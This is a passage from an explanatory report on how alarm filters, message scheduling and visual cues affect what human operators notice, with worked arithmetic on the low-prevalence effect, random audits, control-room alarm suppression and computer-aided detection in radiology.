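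Combining several filters can raise r, but it also makes the list longer. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran 11 AI reviewing systems on them. The best system found 71 errors, and all 11 together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. Together the systems produced more than 3,600 comments, counting duplicates, compared with 512 from the best system, so someone who had to read them all would again have the workload that the filter was meant to reduce. Litvak didn't measure how many of the comments were wrong.

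An independent filter would need information that the machine doesn't have, which could be employers' payroll records for SNAP, or a radar track in addition to the filed flight plan for an air traffic display. Training the filter on different data would also help. Designers would still have to test both systems on errors that people have confirmed and count how often the two fail together.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

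The notice rate depends on how much time the operator has for each item and on how common errors are. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in pictures that somewhat resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one in 100 did.

Many later experiments have found the same pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets are rare, people need more evidence before they report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items doesn't reliably change. This shift was larger in experiments that told people after every picture whether they had been right, probably because the feedback mostly confirmed that "nothing there" was correct. Smaller studies tended to find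 larger shifts, so publication bias may exaggerate the average.

Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, which kept the share of scans with cancer at about 1 percent. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 scans in one laboratory session, where half the scans showed cancer, they missed 12 percent. The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, but motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

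If the rarity of cancer explains the whole difference in these results, a filter that raised the share of scans with cancer from 1 to 50 percent would raise the share of cancers that radiologists notice, among those they are shown, from 70 to 88 percent. The filter would have to show them at least 0.70 / 0.88, or 80 percent, of all the cancers for them to catch as many as they would without it, unless they also used the time saved to look longer at each scan.

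In the invented example, errors make up 2 percent of the items without a filter, 18 percent of the good filter's list and 4 percent of the poor filter's. Using the same notice rate for both filters therefore made the poor filter look better than it should, because its operator would probably notice less than 60 percent of the errors. The higher notice rate with the good filter may also come with more false alarms, since people who expect errors are quicker to report them. Evans's radiologists wrongly called 27 percent of the healthy scans abnormal in the laboratory and 20 percent in the clinic, although that difference was not statistically significant.

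An operator may miss a rare kind of error even when the list contains plenty of other errors. Mitroff and Biggs analyzed data from a phone game in which players look for banned items in X-rays of luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The researchers' paper, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, reports a logarithmic relationship, so each halving of an item's frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. A filter that hides most errors of one kind may therefore also make the operator less likely to notice the few that get through, because that kind becomes so rare on the list.

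Letting people change their last answer is an easy way to fix some misses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, gave half of their 20 participants a key for doing this. When 2 percent of the pictures contained a target, people without the key missed 31 percent of the targets and people with it missed 10 percent. Participants had often seen the target but pressed "absent" too quickly. An undo button would probably help an operator who approves items every few seconds, but it may help radiologists less because they usually spend much longer on each scan. In a study of 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute misses to drifting attention instead, which an undo button would do little to fix.

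The effect also doesn't always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Most of the evidence comes from searching pictures, whereas many operators review text or proposed actions. One exception is an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, in which 20, 5 or 1 percent of the emails people sorted were malicious. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, a review that describes the experiment, concludes that attackers have the advantage when attacks are infrequent.

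### Errors that nobody counts

A harmful filter can appear to help the operator catch more errors. With the poor filter in the invented example, the operator catches 2.4 of the 4 errors on the list, or 60 percent. A manager who examines only the items the operator reviewed would conclude that the catch rate had quadrupled from 15 percent, when it had fallen to 12 percent of all 20 errors. None of the 16 hidden errors is reported unless it causes damage that somebody traces back to the filter.

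The operator doesn't learn about the errors the filter hides, and so has no reason to distrust it. Retraining can make things worse. If engineers update the filter using past decisions and treat everything that nobody objected to as correct, the hidden errors are included as examples of correct decisions, and the filter will hide more of the same kind.

Agreement between the machine and the filter is weak evidence that an item is correct. Gorbett and colleagues exposed some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking two models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check misses the error because their answers are as consistent as correct ones. On three sets of claims, 8 to 37 percent of what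 two models agreed on in their written answers was false, and the check could prove only 2 to 11 percent false.

### Random audits

The remedy is to have someone check a random sample of the hidden items. If a share p of them is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the largest error rate that a clean sample cannot rule out with 95 percent confidence:

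largest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / n

An auditor who checks 300 hidden items and finds no errors can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 1 percent. If the filter hid 10,000 items, there could still be up to about 100 errors among them. To lower that limit to 10, the auditor would have to check nearly 3,000 items and find no errors, which would use up much of the attention that the filter saved.

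Audits are better at exposing a bad filter than at proving that one is excellent. The poor filter in the invented example hid 16 errors among 900 items. A random sample of 100 of those items would include at least one error about 85 percent of the time, and a sample of 300 almost always would.

This arithmetic assumes that the auditor recognizes every error in the sample. If the auditor notices only a share d, the limit becomes 3 / (n × d). If an auditor checks 300 items and finds no errors, 10,000 hidden items could still contain up to about 167 errors at a notice rate of 60 percent, or about 670 at 15 percent. Errors are usually rare among hidden items, and people tend to miss rare targets, so auditors need more time or better information than the operator has.

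The SNAP program has audits of this kind. Every month, each state draws a random sample of households that receive benefits, so no AI system influences which households are checked. The state's auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new information, so they can find an undisclosed job even if the application contains no sign of it. Such audits are possible only if the system keeps the information it hides from its operators. The audit log and forced reviews in the submarine design serve this purpose, and Conklin and colleagues warn against moving risk into an "unauditable gate."

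An auditor can find more errors with the same effort by checking riskier items more often. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a filter hides 10,000 items. It rates 1,000 of them as riskier, and these contain 80 errors. The other 9,000 contain 20. The auditor has time for 300 checks.

| | Same rate for all items | Riskier items more often |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier items checked | 30 | 200 |
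| Other items checked | 270 | 100 |
| Errors found, on average | 3 | 16.2 |
| Checks per error found | 100 | 18.5 |
| Errors still possible among the other 9,000 if the sample of them is clean | about 100 | about 270 |

The auditor now does less than a fifth of the work for each error found. However, the sample's error rate no longer matches the overall rate, because 16 errors in 300 checks is about 5 percent and the true rate is 1 percent. To correct this, the auditor has to weight each error by the number of items that its check represents, which is 5 for the riskier items, since one in 5 was checked, and 90 for the others.

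The auditor also knows less about the supposedly safe items. Checking another 170 of them, for a total of 470 checks, would bring the limit back down to about 100 errors.

How much this method helps depends on how accurate the risk ratings are. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank the claims that two models both accepted. Of the tenth it ranked most suspicious, 31 to 48 percent were false, compared with 5 to 18 percent of a random selection. But it ranked claims much less accurately on kinds of data it had not been trained on. If the filter itself produces the ratings, the errors it tends to miss will mostly be among the items it rates as safe, so part of the audit should ignore the ratings and sample all hidden items at the same rate.

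## Filtering and delaying alarms and messages in cockpits and control rooms

A control room's alarm system compares thousands of measurements with limits called setpoints and alerts the operators when a measurement goes out of range. In a serious upset, one failure can push many measurements out of range at once, so the alarms arrive in a burst when the crew has the least time to read them.

### More alarms than anyone can read

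In March 1979, a feedwater pump failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor shut itself down. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, explains that the operators had no indication that the valve was stuck and no instrument that showed how much coolant was in the core. They judged the coolant level from a tank elsewhere in the system, held on to wrong explanations, and made the problem worse, and part of the core melted.

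The President's Commission on the Three Mile Island accident found that more than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The plant's designers had recognized the danger of too many alarms, but nobody fixed the problem. A shift supervisor told the commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, so operators had to spot each new alarm among dozens of old ones. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000), a single button silenced all the sounds and stopped all the flashing lights, so operators who silenced the noise also lost the signs of which alarms were new.

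Fewer alarms would have given the crew more time to think, but filtering could not have alerted them to the valve, because the plant had no alarm for it. Some newer systems therefore generate alarms when an expected event does not happen, for instance when the control rods have not dropped fully within a set time after a shutdown. These alarms can reveal faults that other alarms do not cover, but they also increase the total number of alarms.

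Engineers commonly call it an alarm flood when one operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes. According to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*, EEMUA, a British association of industrial equipment users, describes that rate in its guidelines as "very likely to be unacceptable." In the experiment the article covers, students performed almost equally well at rates from one to ten alarms in ten minutes, but significantly worse at 20, which suggests the guideline is somewhat cautious. During the Three Mile Island accident, the alarm rate reached at least ten times that limit within a few minutes.

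An alarm setpoint close to the normal operating value detects faults early but also reacts to harmless fluctuations, and operators who get many false alarms demand more evidence before they act. The most sensitive alarm system may therefore not be the safest. In an invented example, a tight setpoint detects 99 percent of real faults, but operators act on only 60 percent of the resulting true alarms, so they deal with about 59 percent of the faults. A looser setpoint detects 95 percent, and operators act on 85 percent of the true alarms, so they deal with about 81 percent.

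Operators also miss alarms that no filter has removed. Many control rooms replaced panels of labeled lights with scrolling lists of messages. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's experiment, operators disliked having alarms on pages they couldn't see, yet most stopped scrolling when they got busy. In Kragt's simulated chemical plant, 24 trainees performed worse with lists than with fixed panels, especially when there were many alarms. A filter that shortened such lists would therefore not have to be very accurate to do more good than harm.

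### What each technique can hide

The mildest technique is to sort alarms by priority. EEMUA and the International Society of Automation suggest that about 5 percent should be high priority, 15 percent medium and 80 percent low, according to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*. In a flood of 100 alarms with that mix, the operator can start with the five high-priority ones. The students in the earlier experiment did about 40 percent better with 20 alarms in ten minutes when the display grouped them by priority.

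Sorting alarms by priority doesn't remove any, but a busy operator may never reach the low-priority ones. Designers usually assign priorities before anything has gone wrong. For example, a low level in a backup tank matters little until the main tank fails, but its alarm may still be ranked as low priority after that.

Alarm systems can also wait a few seconds to see whether a reading stays out of range, so that momentary flickers don't trigger alarms. This wait hides real disturbances that are brief and delays alarms for longer ones. Validation discards readings that look wrong, such as those that disagree with a second sensor.

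A rule of this type contributed to the confusion aboard Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The Airbus A330's stall warning ignored readings of the wing's angle to the airflow when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, because those readings are normally unreliable at such speeds. The aircraft stalled so deeply that its measured speed fell below this limit, so the system rejected valid readings and the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the measured speed rose and the warning came back.

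Suppression by cause removes alarms that follow from a fault the operator already knows about. If a pump stops, the flow downstream drops, so the system shows "pump trip" and suppresses "low flow." But a leak in the same pipe also lowers the flow. Suppose the operator starts a backup pump and the flow stays low. If the first pump's alarm is still active, the rule keeps hiding the alarm that would reveal the leak. Designers can reduce this risk by ending the suppression after a set time, or when the backup pump starts.

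Suppression by operating phase removes alarms for conditions that are normal at a certain stage, such as low pressure while a plant is starting up. It can hide a real loss of pressure during startup, and many true alarms if the software uses the wrong phase.

Airliners use the same method during take-off. The pilots must decide whether to continue before the aircraft is going too fast to stop on the remaining runway. An alert about a minor fault might lead them to abandon the take-off at high speed, which is often more dangerous than flying with the fault. The Airbus A320's warning system therefore holds back many alerts from 80 knots until the aircraft has climbed to 1,500 feet. Engine fire warnings still get through, and the screen shows a message while other alerts are being held back.

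If an aircraft gains 4 knots a second, lifts off at 140 knots and climbs at 2,500 feet a minute, this period lasts 15 seconds on the runway and 36 seconds in the air. The alert for a generator that failed just after 80 knots would therefore be delayed by about 50 seconds. In most cases the delay does no harm, because the crew would have continued the takeoff anyway. It does harm if the fault would have justified stopping while there was still enough runway, and the designers wrongly judged that the alert could wait.

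The take-off rule is easier to defend than most rules that suppress alarms because it applies only briefly, ends automatically and takes effect at a time pilots know in advance. A similar rule for power plant startup could hide a true alarm for many hours, because startup may take that long.

Shelving lets an operator temporarily hide a chosen alarm, such as one that sounds every minute because of a broken sensor. This is an adaptable form of filtering, so the operator who shelved the alarm knows it is hidden, but the next shift may not. A shelved alarm also can't warn of a real fault in the same equipment. A time limit and a list of shelved alarms at each handover help with both problems. Operators in the nuclear experiment worried similarly that if a colleague changed the degree of alarm reduction during a disturbance, someone else might misread the screen.

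Statistical and AI-based grouping learns which alarms tend to occur together and combines them into one entry. This could reduce a screen full of alarms to a single line labeled "turbine trip." The risk is that a rare fault can set off almost the same alarms as a common one. Suppose every recorded turbine trip produced the same 12 alarms, and the software recognizes a trip when at least 90 percent of the active alarms belong to that set. If a steam leak adds a thirteenth alarm, 12 of the 13 alarms, or 92 percent, still match, so the software may fold the new alarm into the group even though it is the only alarm that indicates something unusual. A better design would use the learned pattern to pick out the alarms that don't fit.

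### Early tests with plant operators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report also reviews earlier experiments on alarm reduction, and the table lists four of the main ones. HALO was a Norwegian system that used logic to handle alarms, and the Dynamic Priorities Alarm System was Japanese.

| System and participants | What happened to minor alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HALO, inexperienced students looking at still displays | Removed | More accurate diagnosis of some disturbances, but no faster |
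| HALO, seven crews of two in a simulator | About half of all alarms removed | Little effect |
| Dynamic Priorities Alarm System, nine crews of three | Shown in a different color | First fault identified no faster, but second fault found faster in three of four scenarios |
| Electric Power Research Institute display, licensed operators | Suppressed if they normally follow a shutdown | Half as many unusual alarms missed as with ordinary tiles |

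The simulator test of HALO is the most discouraging. Crews detected 81 percent of events early in a scenario but only 51 percent of late ones, which occurred after other alarms had built up. Reducing alarms should help most with the late events, but removing half the alarms didn't solve the problem. The comparison was imperfect because one version of the system changed both the display and the number of alarms.

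The Japanese system helped crews find a second fault. It marked alarms red if the operator had to act, yellow if automatic equipment should respond, and green if they only reported status. The researchers concluded that the system made crews less fixated on the first fault. It hid no alarms, so crews could still notice a misclassified one.

The Electric Power Research Institute test comes closest to measuring what a filter should achieve, because it counted the unusual alarms that operators missed. But one operator objected that the timing of routine alarms helps a crew understand what is happening. A predictable alarm can still be useful, since its absence or late arrival may be the first sign that a shutdown is not going as planned.

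### The Halden experiment

These earlier studies often changed several features of the alarm system at once. O'Hara, Brown and colleagues therefore ran a more careful experiment for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission at the Halden research simulator in Norway. Twelve professional operators from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland worked in crews of two. Each crew handled 16 disturbances, such as a small coolant leak or the loss of a main transformer, for a total of 96 trials. Each disturbance lasted 30 to 45 minutes.

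The researchers compared no filtering with two levels of filtering. The lighter level filtered nuisance alarms, such as those from equipment that wasn't running, and cut the total by about half. The heavier level also filtered redundant alarms, such as those that followed from a known cause, and cut the total by about three quarters. In some trials, the system suppressed the filtered alarms but let operators call them up. In others, it moved them to a separate low-priority list that stayed in view.

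The researchers measured performance by comparing the state of the plant with the best achievable result and by having an expert check the crew's actions against an ideal response. They paused each scenario three times to test the operators' situation awareness with questions about the plant's recent past, present and likely future. The operators also rated their workload during these pauses.

| | No reduction | About 50% fewer alarms | About 75% fewer alarms |
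|---|---|---|---|
| Task score with tiles and message lists (higher is better) | About 76 | 68 | 76 |
| Operators who liked it most | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Operators who liked it least | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

All the operators preferred having fewer alarms, but reducing the number did not clearly improve their work. They did better with the heavier level of reduction than with the lighter one (p < 0.05), but no better than when every alarm was shown, and alarm processing had no significant effect on the state of the plant. The type of display seemed to matter at least as much as the reduction. In simple scenarios, crews scored 88 when every alarm had a fixed tile and 75 when only key alarms had one and the rest appeared in lists. In complex scenarios, the scores were 70 and 73.

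The effects were probably small partly because every crew detected and handled every disturbance. By the break-even condition, a filter can do little to help operators who already notice nearly everything. The simulator also gave the crews detailed diagrams and trend graphs. One operator said that once he recognized a disturbance, he stopped using the alarm system and turned to the diagrams. The results might be quite different in an older control room, where operators depend more on alarms.

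Ten of the 12 operators preferred suppression to the separate list, which they found distracting and seldom useful. But their situation awareness was better with suppression only early in a scenario, and worse late in it (p < 0.01). When the system hid three quarters of the alarms, operators rated their workload at 41, compared with 37 when those alarms were on the separate list. With the lighter reduction, they rated it at 37 with suppression and 39 with the list.

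The researchers noted that other measures showed no harm from suppression, and suggested that operators remained aware of the critical information. That is plausible, and with so many tests, some of the differences are probably due to chance. But operators said they use routine alarms to confirm that a shutdown is proceeding as expected. When those alarms are suppressed, operators have to look for them, which takes effort late in a disturbance.

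Fatigue could make this worse on a real shift. In one study that Hinss and colleagues review, 35 minutes of continuous work weakened people's deliberate control of attention but not their automatic response to things that stand out. In another, mentally tired people explored a complex interface less systematically. Operators have to decide to open a list of suppressed alarms, whereas a sounding alarm draws their attention automatically, so just making the list available is a weak safeguard at the end of a night shift.

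The operators identified no important information that the processing had removed, which is good evidence that the rules suited these 16 disturbances. But the researchers deliberately tested only well-designed systems, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a rule hides an important alarm. Several operators worried about this. One said he favored the maximum reduction only on the assumption that the logic was 100 percent correct.

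### Managing the whole screen and the flow of messages

Some systems manage nearly everything the operator sees. The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an assistant for the crew of a future attack and scout helicopter, included a Cockpit Information Manager. Miller's *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* lists six of the manager's behaviors that pilots could notice: estimating what the crew intended to do, choosing which page to display, selecting symbols and removing clutter, positioning windows, panning and zooming the map, and allocating tasks.

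Unlike an alarm filter, such a system can bring relevant information forward as well as hide the rest, but its mistakes can also affect more of the display. If the software mistakes the crew's escape from a threat for an attack on a target, it may open the weapons page, zoom in on the target and remove the symbols along the escape route. Because these changes are consistent with one another, the pilots have little reason to suspect an error. An alarm filter that wrongly hid one symbol would leave the rest of the map unchanged.

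Miller reports pilots' attitudes toward these behaviors and how effective they found them in full-mission simulations. Pilots may switch off an aid they dislike, so their attitudes matter, but the Halden operators strongly preferred an aid that barely changed their performance. The Army and Boeing finished the program after six years and an $80 million contract and passed its results to Boeing's work on uncrewed combat aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate data set for shift to UCAV program*.

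Simplifying a display can also leave operators without the detail they need to judge the machine's output. Cummings and Bruni showed military personnel two displays for assigning missiles to missions. One listed the detailed data, and the other showed it graphically and used a search algorithm to narrow the options. The participants generally agreed that the detailed display caused too much work, but felt that the graphical one showed too little for them to fully understand the problem.

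Researchers in the US military's Augmented Cognition program used workload sensing in a Communications Scheduler, which delayed low-priority messages while the user was under high load. There is a good case for this because switching between tasks slows people down and causes errors. Hinss and colleagues describe an experiment with 33 people in which this effect grew as the participants tired. Holding routine messages until the user is less busy may therefore help most late in a long operation.

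However, a message can become more important while it is delayed. Suppose a patrol leader is directing several vehicles when a low-priority message reports that a bridge is closed. The scheduler holds the message for 12 minutes because the leader is busy. Seven minutes into the delay, the leader, unaware of the closure, sends a vehicle toward the bridge, and the message becomes important. A later urgent message to "use the other route" might also make no sense to someone who hasn't heard about the bridge. A scheduler can reduce this risk by reassessing its queue whenever the user's plans change, but it needs information about those plans. A test that measures only responses to urgent messages would miss the problem, so researchers also need to ask users about the delayed ones.

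Errors in workload sensing also cause errors in message scheduling. Cummings and colleagues, who describe a related project called the Cognitive Cockpit, considered physiological triggers possible in the laboratory but not ready for operational use.

### False alarms in hospitals

Hospital monitors produce alarms more slowly but more persistently. Conklin and colleagues cite studies in which 85 to 99.4 percent of clinical alarms were invalid, and report that intensive care nurses may face up to 350 alarms per bed per day. Nurses who hear so many false alarms respond more slowly to true ones. In 2011, the patient-safety organization ECRI ranked alarms as the top health technology hazard.

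An AI filter could remove most of these alarms, but the number of valid alarms it hides depends heavily on how many valid ones occur. The table applies the same hypothetical filter, which removes 90 percent of invalid alarms and 2 percent of valid ones, to a bed with 350 alarms a day.

| | 85% of alarms are invalid | 99.4% of alarms are invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid alarms per day | 52.5 | 2.1 |
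| Alarms that still sound | 81 | 37 |
| Reduction in alarms | 77% | 89% |
| Share of sounding alarms that are valid | 63% | 6% |
| Valid alarms hidden | About 1 a day | About 1 every 24 days |

In a 20-bed unit, the filter would hide about 21 valid alarms a day in one case and about six a week in the other. Hiding some of these would be harmless, since a brief change that needs no treatment can trigger a valid alarm. But a hospital that measured only the reduction in noise would not detect the difference between the two cases.

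Conklin and colleagues have not tested their submarine design, but they propose judging it by its miss rate, the time taken to deal with each case, and the errors caught for a given amount of the operator's capacity. Hospitals could use similar measures, and count misses by checking a sample of suppressed alarms against patients' records.

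## Highlights, cues and warnings that direct the eyes

A cue marks part of what the operator sees, for example with an arrow, a flashing light or a box around a spot on an X-ray. Unlike a filter, it leaves everything else in view. But the operator may never get around to the unmarked items, so a cue can hide things almost as well as a filter does.

### What a cue saves and what it skips

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, measured how much time a correct cue saves. Volunteers wearing a see-through headset searched a room for one of 32 objects made of toy bricks. Without a cue, the 24 people in the analysis took 10.2 seconds on average and chose the wrong object 18.8 percent of the time. With an arrow on the headset's display that always pointed to the target, they took 4.87 seconds and were wrong 7.3 percent of the time.

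A simple model of search explains most of the saving. If there are n other objects, inspecting each one takes T seconds, and confirming and reporting the target takes a seconds, then on average

time without a cue = a + nT/2

time with a perfect cue = a + T

The division by two is there because people inspect, on average, half of the other objects before finding the target. The measured times imply that the volunteers spent about a third of a second on each object and about 4.5 seconds on everything else.

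In the model, a cue also makes people less likely to find other objects that matter, such as a second threat nobody asked them to look for. Someone who inspects half of the room has an even chance of coming across such an object, while someone who follows the arrow inspects one object and stops. The cue does not make the marked object easier to recognize. In *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing*, Hulleman, Li and Wolfe tracked the eyes of people searching for a letter T among Ls and concluded that marking the items only guided attention to them.

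A cueing system can fail by marking something unimportant (a wrong cue) or by leaving something important unmarked (a missing cue). The operator can examine and reject a wrong cue, but when a cue is missing, the operator has to find the item without help, often while other cues are drawing attention elsewhere.

### The unmarked nuclear device

*Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) describes the best-known experiment on missing cues, a simulated scouting mission. Sixteen people, half of them military personnel, sat in a room with hilly terrain projected on its walls and searched for a tank, a soldier or a land mine. A simulated helmet display showed an arrow toward every tank and half of the mines, but never toward a soldier. Once the target came into view, a frame replaced the arrow.

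In one trial in ten, the terrain also contained a nuclear device, near a tank or a soldier. The display never cued the device, but the researchers gave it more contrast with the background than the other targets and told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else.

People found cued mines much faster than uncued ones and about as accurately. But they reported the nuclear device, the most important target, in only 53 percent of the trials in which it was near a cued tank, compared with 72 percent when it was near an uncued soldier (p = 0.002).

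Part of that difference may come from the experiment's design. Each trial ended as soon as the participant reported one target, so someone the arrow led quickly to the tank had no chance to notice the device afterwards. A real scout could keep looking. Soldiers also took longer to find than tanks, which gave participants more time to come across the device.

More recent evidence suggests a smaller effect. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, ran three experiments, on a desktop screen, in a see-through headset and in virtual reality. People searched for a routine target, which the system sometimes cued, and for a rarer and more important one, which it never did. In all three experiments, they missed the important target somewhat more often when the routine one was cued, but the difference was not significant even in the pooled data from 119 people (p = 0.14). The 95 percent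 confidence interval ran from 1 percentage point fewer misses to 10 points more, which includes no effect but excludes one as large as the 19 points in the scouting mission. The estimate is imprecise because the important target appeared only rarely, and an increase in misses of a few percentage points is the most reasonable guess for tasks like these.

### When the arrow is wrong

The evidence on wrong cues is much stronger. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* by Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), 56 students searched a room for one of 48 objects. The researchers warned half of the students that the cue, an arrow, was not perfectly reliable, and it was wrong in 17 percent of their trials. In those trials, the arrow pointed to an object that resembled the target, but the target was not in the room, and the students were supposed to report that it was absent.

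Students responded correctly in 89 percent of trials when the arrow was right, 65 percent when there was no cue, and 13 percent when the arrow was wrong. Each student saw only two wrong arrows, so the 13 percent represents about 7 correct responses out of 56. Still, the drop of 76 percentage points between right and wrong arrows is far too large to blame on chance.

Rejecting the arrow also took longer, an average of 41 seconds compared with 11 for students who accepted the lookalike. Students who rejected it had to search the rest of the room to be sure that the target was absent, which is the work the arrow was supposed to save. An operator under time pressure would probably reject even fewer wrong cues.

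The arrow was nevertheless worth having by the usual measure. If it is right in a share q of trials, and people respond to it as these students did, their accuracy is

accuracy = 89q + 13(1 − q)

Accuracy with the arrow exceeds the unaided 65 percent whenever the arrow is right more than about 68 percent of the time. If the arrow is right 83 percent of the time, accuracy is 76 percent. An organization that looked only at average accuracy would adopt the arrow, and its operators would catch about one in eight of the arrow's errors.

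Cues that help less when they are right may also do less harm when they are wrong. Some trials showed a picture of the target instead of its location. Students were slower with the picture than with no cue, but when the room contained only the lookalike, they responded correctly in either 43 or 57 percent of trials (the paper gives both figures). The comparison with the arrow is a little unfair, because the picture still showed the true target, which helped students tell it from the lookalike. But other experiments show a similar tradeoff. In an earlier study of soldiers that Warden and colleagues describe, an arrow in a headset helped more than a cue on a hand-held screen when it was right, and misled people more when it was wrong. In Warden's later experiments, people searched faster with two cues, one for the general direction and one for the exact spot, than with a single cue, but they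 made slightly more errors when both pointed to the wrong place.

### Computer marks on medical images

For decades, radiologists have used computer-aided detection software that draws boxes around suspicious areas of a mammogram or chest X-ray. The radiologist decides whether each one matters and, because the whole image stays in view, can still find a tumor the software missed. That isn't possible when AI selects which scans get read and nobody opens the others.

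Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared the effects of wrong marks and missing marks. She trained students to recognize tumors in mammograms and then showed them 1,000 images, 100 of which contained a tumor. The software had supposedly marked the tumor in 60 of these, marked the wrong place in 20 and marked nothing in the other 20. It had also put a box on 225 of the 900 healthy images. Students missed the fewest tumors when the box was in the right place, more when it was in the wrong place, and the most when there was no box.

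Tumors were much rarer in the unmarked images, which helps to explain why the software did so much harm when it failed to mark one. Of the 305 images with a box, 80 (26 percent) contained a tumor, compared with 20 of the 695 images without a box (2.9 percent). The students knew that the software would probably mark a tumor, so they had good reason to expect nothing in an unmarked image. But people tend to miss what they rarely find, and in the unmarked images the students had to search without the software's help.

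The experiment does not show that a wrong mark is safer than a missing one. Students reported only whether an image contained a tumor, not where, so a student who mistook the wrongly marked tissue for a tumor and never saw the real one would still have been scored as correct.

Conspicuous marks may also make people stop searching too soon. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which a conspicuous but irrelevant item led people to give up sooner and miss more targets. One remedy is to show the marks later. In a second experiment, Kunar had students search each image and give an answer before the boxes appeared, then let them change it. They missed fewer tumors overall than when the boxes were there from the start (p = 0.003), especially when the box was in the wrong place, and raised no more false alarms.

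This works only if people see the marks every time and search properly beforehand. When students could choose whether to see the boxes, they asked for them in only 34 percent of trials. They missed more tumors than when the boxes appeared automatically (32 percent against 26) but had fewer false alarms (17 percent against 30). In an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and others that Kunar cites, people who knew marks would follow covered less of the image in their first search than people who expected none, possibly because they relied on the software to catch what they missed.

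### Where radiologists look

Two recent eye-tracking studies of radiologists reached opposite results on whether marks narrow the search. Gommers and others had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI support. With AI, the radiologists looked longer at the areas with lesions and covered less of the breast. In one example, reproduced in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, a radiologist read the mammogram of a woman who did not have cancer, and their gaze covered 12.3 percent of the breast without AI and 9.2 percent with it.

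A narrower search isn't necessarily worse, because healthy tissue contains no tumors to find. In *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2025), the radiologists' AUC, a score for how well their ratings separate cancers from healthy cases, was 4 percent higher with AI. Their sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not differ. But these averages cover all the cancers, so they don't show whether the radiologists became worse at finding the ones the AI missed.

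In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass that might be cancer. They read every X-ray once with boxes and again at least two weeks later without them. The researchers placed the boxes to mark 80 percent of the nodules and told the radiologists this figure.

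On X-rays with a correctly marked nodule, the radiologists' eyes reached it 1.3 seconds sooner with the boxes. But they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs, the reverse of the mammography result. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this as finding the nodule fast and then verifying thoroughly. The session with boxes always came first, so the radiologists may also have taken longer because the task was new, and worked faster by the second session.

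The paper reports each radiologist's accuracy in percentages, which convert to the following counts for all three together.

| | With boxes | Without boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules found when a box marked them | 257 of 288 (89%) | 207 of 288 (72%) |
| Nodules found when the X-ray had no box | 17 of 36 (47%) | 20 of 36 (56%) |
| Nodules found when the only box was in the wrong place | 15 of 36 (42%) | 21 of 36 (58%) |
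| All nodules found | 289 of 360 (80%) | 248 of 360 (69%) |

The boxes raised the share of nodules the radiologists found from 69 to 80 percent, but the radiologists became worse at finding nodules the boxes didn't mark. They found 57 percent of those when reading without boxes and 44 percent when reading with them.

The radiologists behind that average differed greatly. Of the 24 unmarked nodules, one radiologist found 16 when reading without boxes but only 2 when reading with them. The other two each found slightly more with the boxes than without. The radiologist who relied on the boxes agreed with nearly every correct one and was by far the fastest reader, typically spending about 5 seconds on an X-ray.

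Whether marks help a given reader depends on the share of nodules the software marks. If marks add g percentage points to the detection of marked nodules and take l points from the detection of unmarked ones, they find more nodules overall only if

share marked > l / (g + l)

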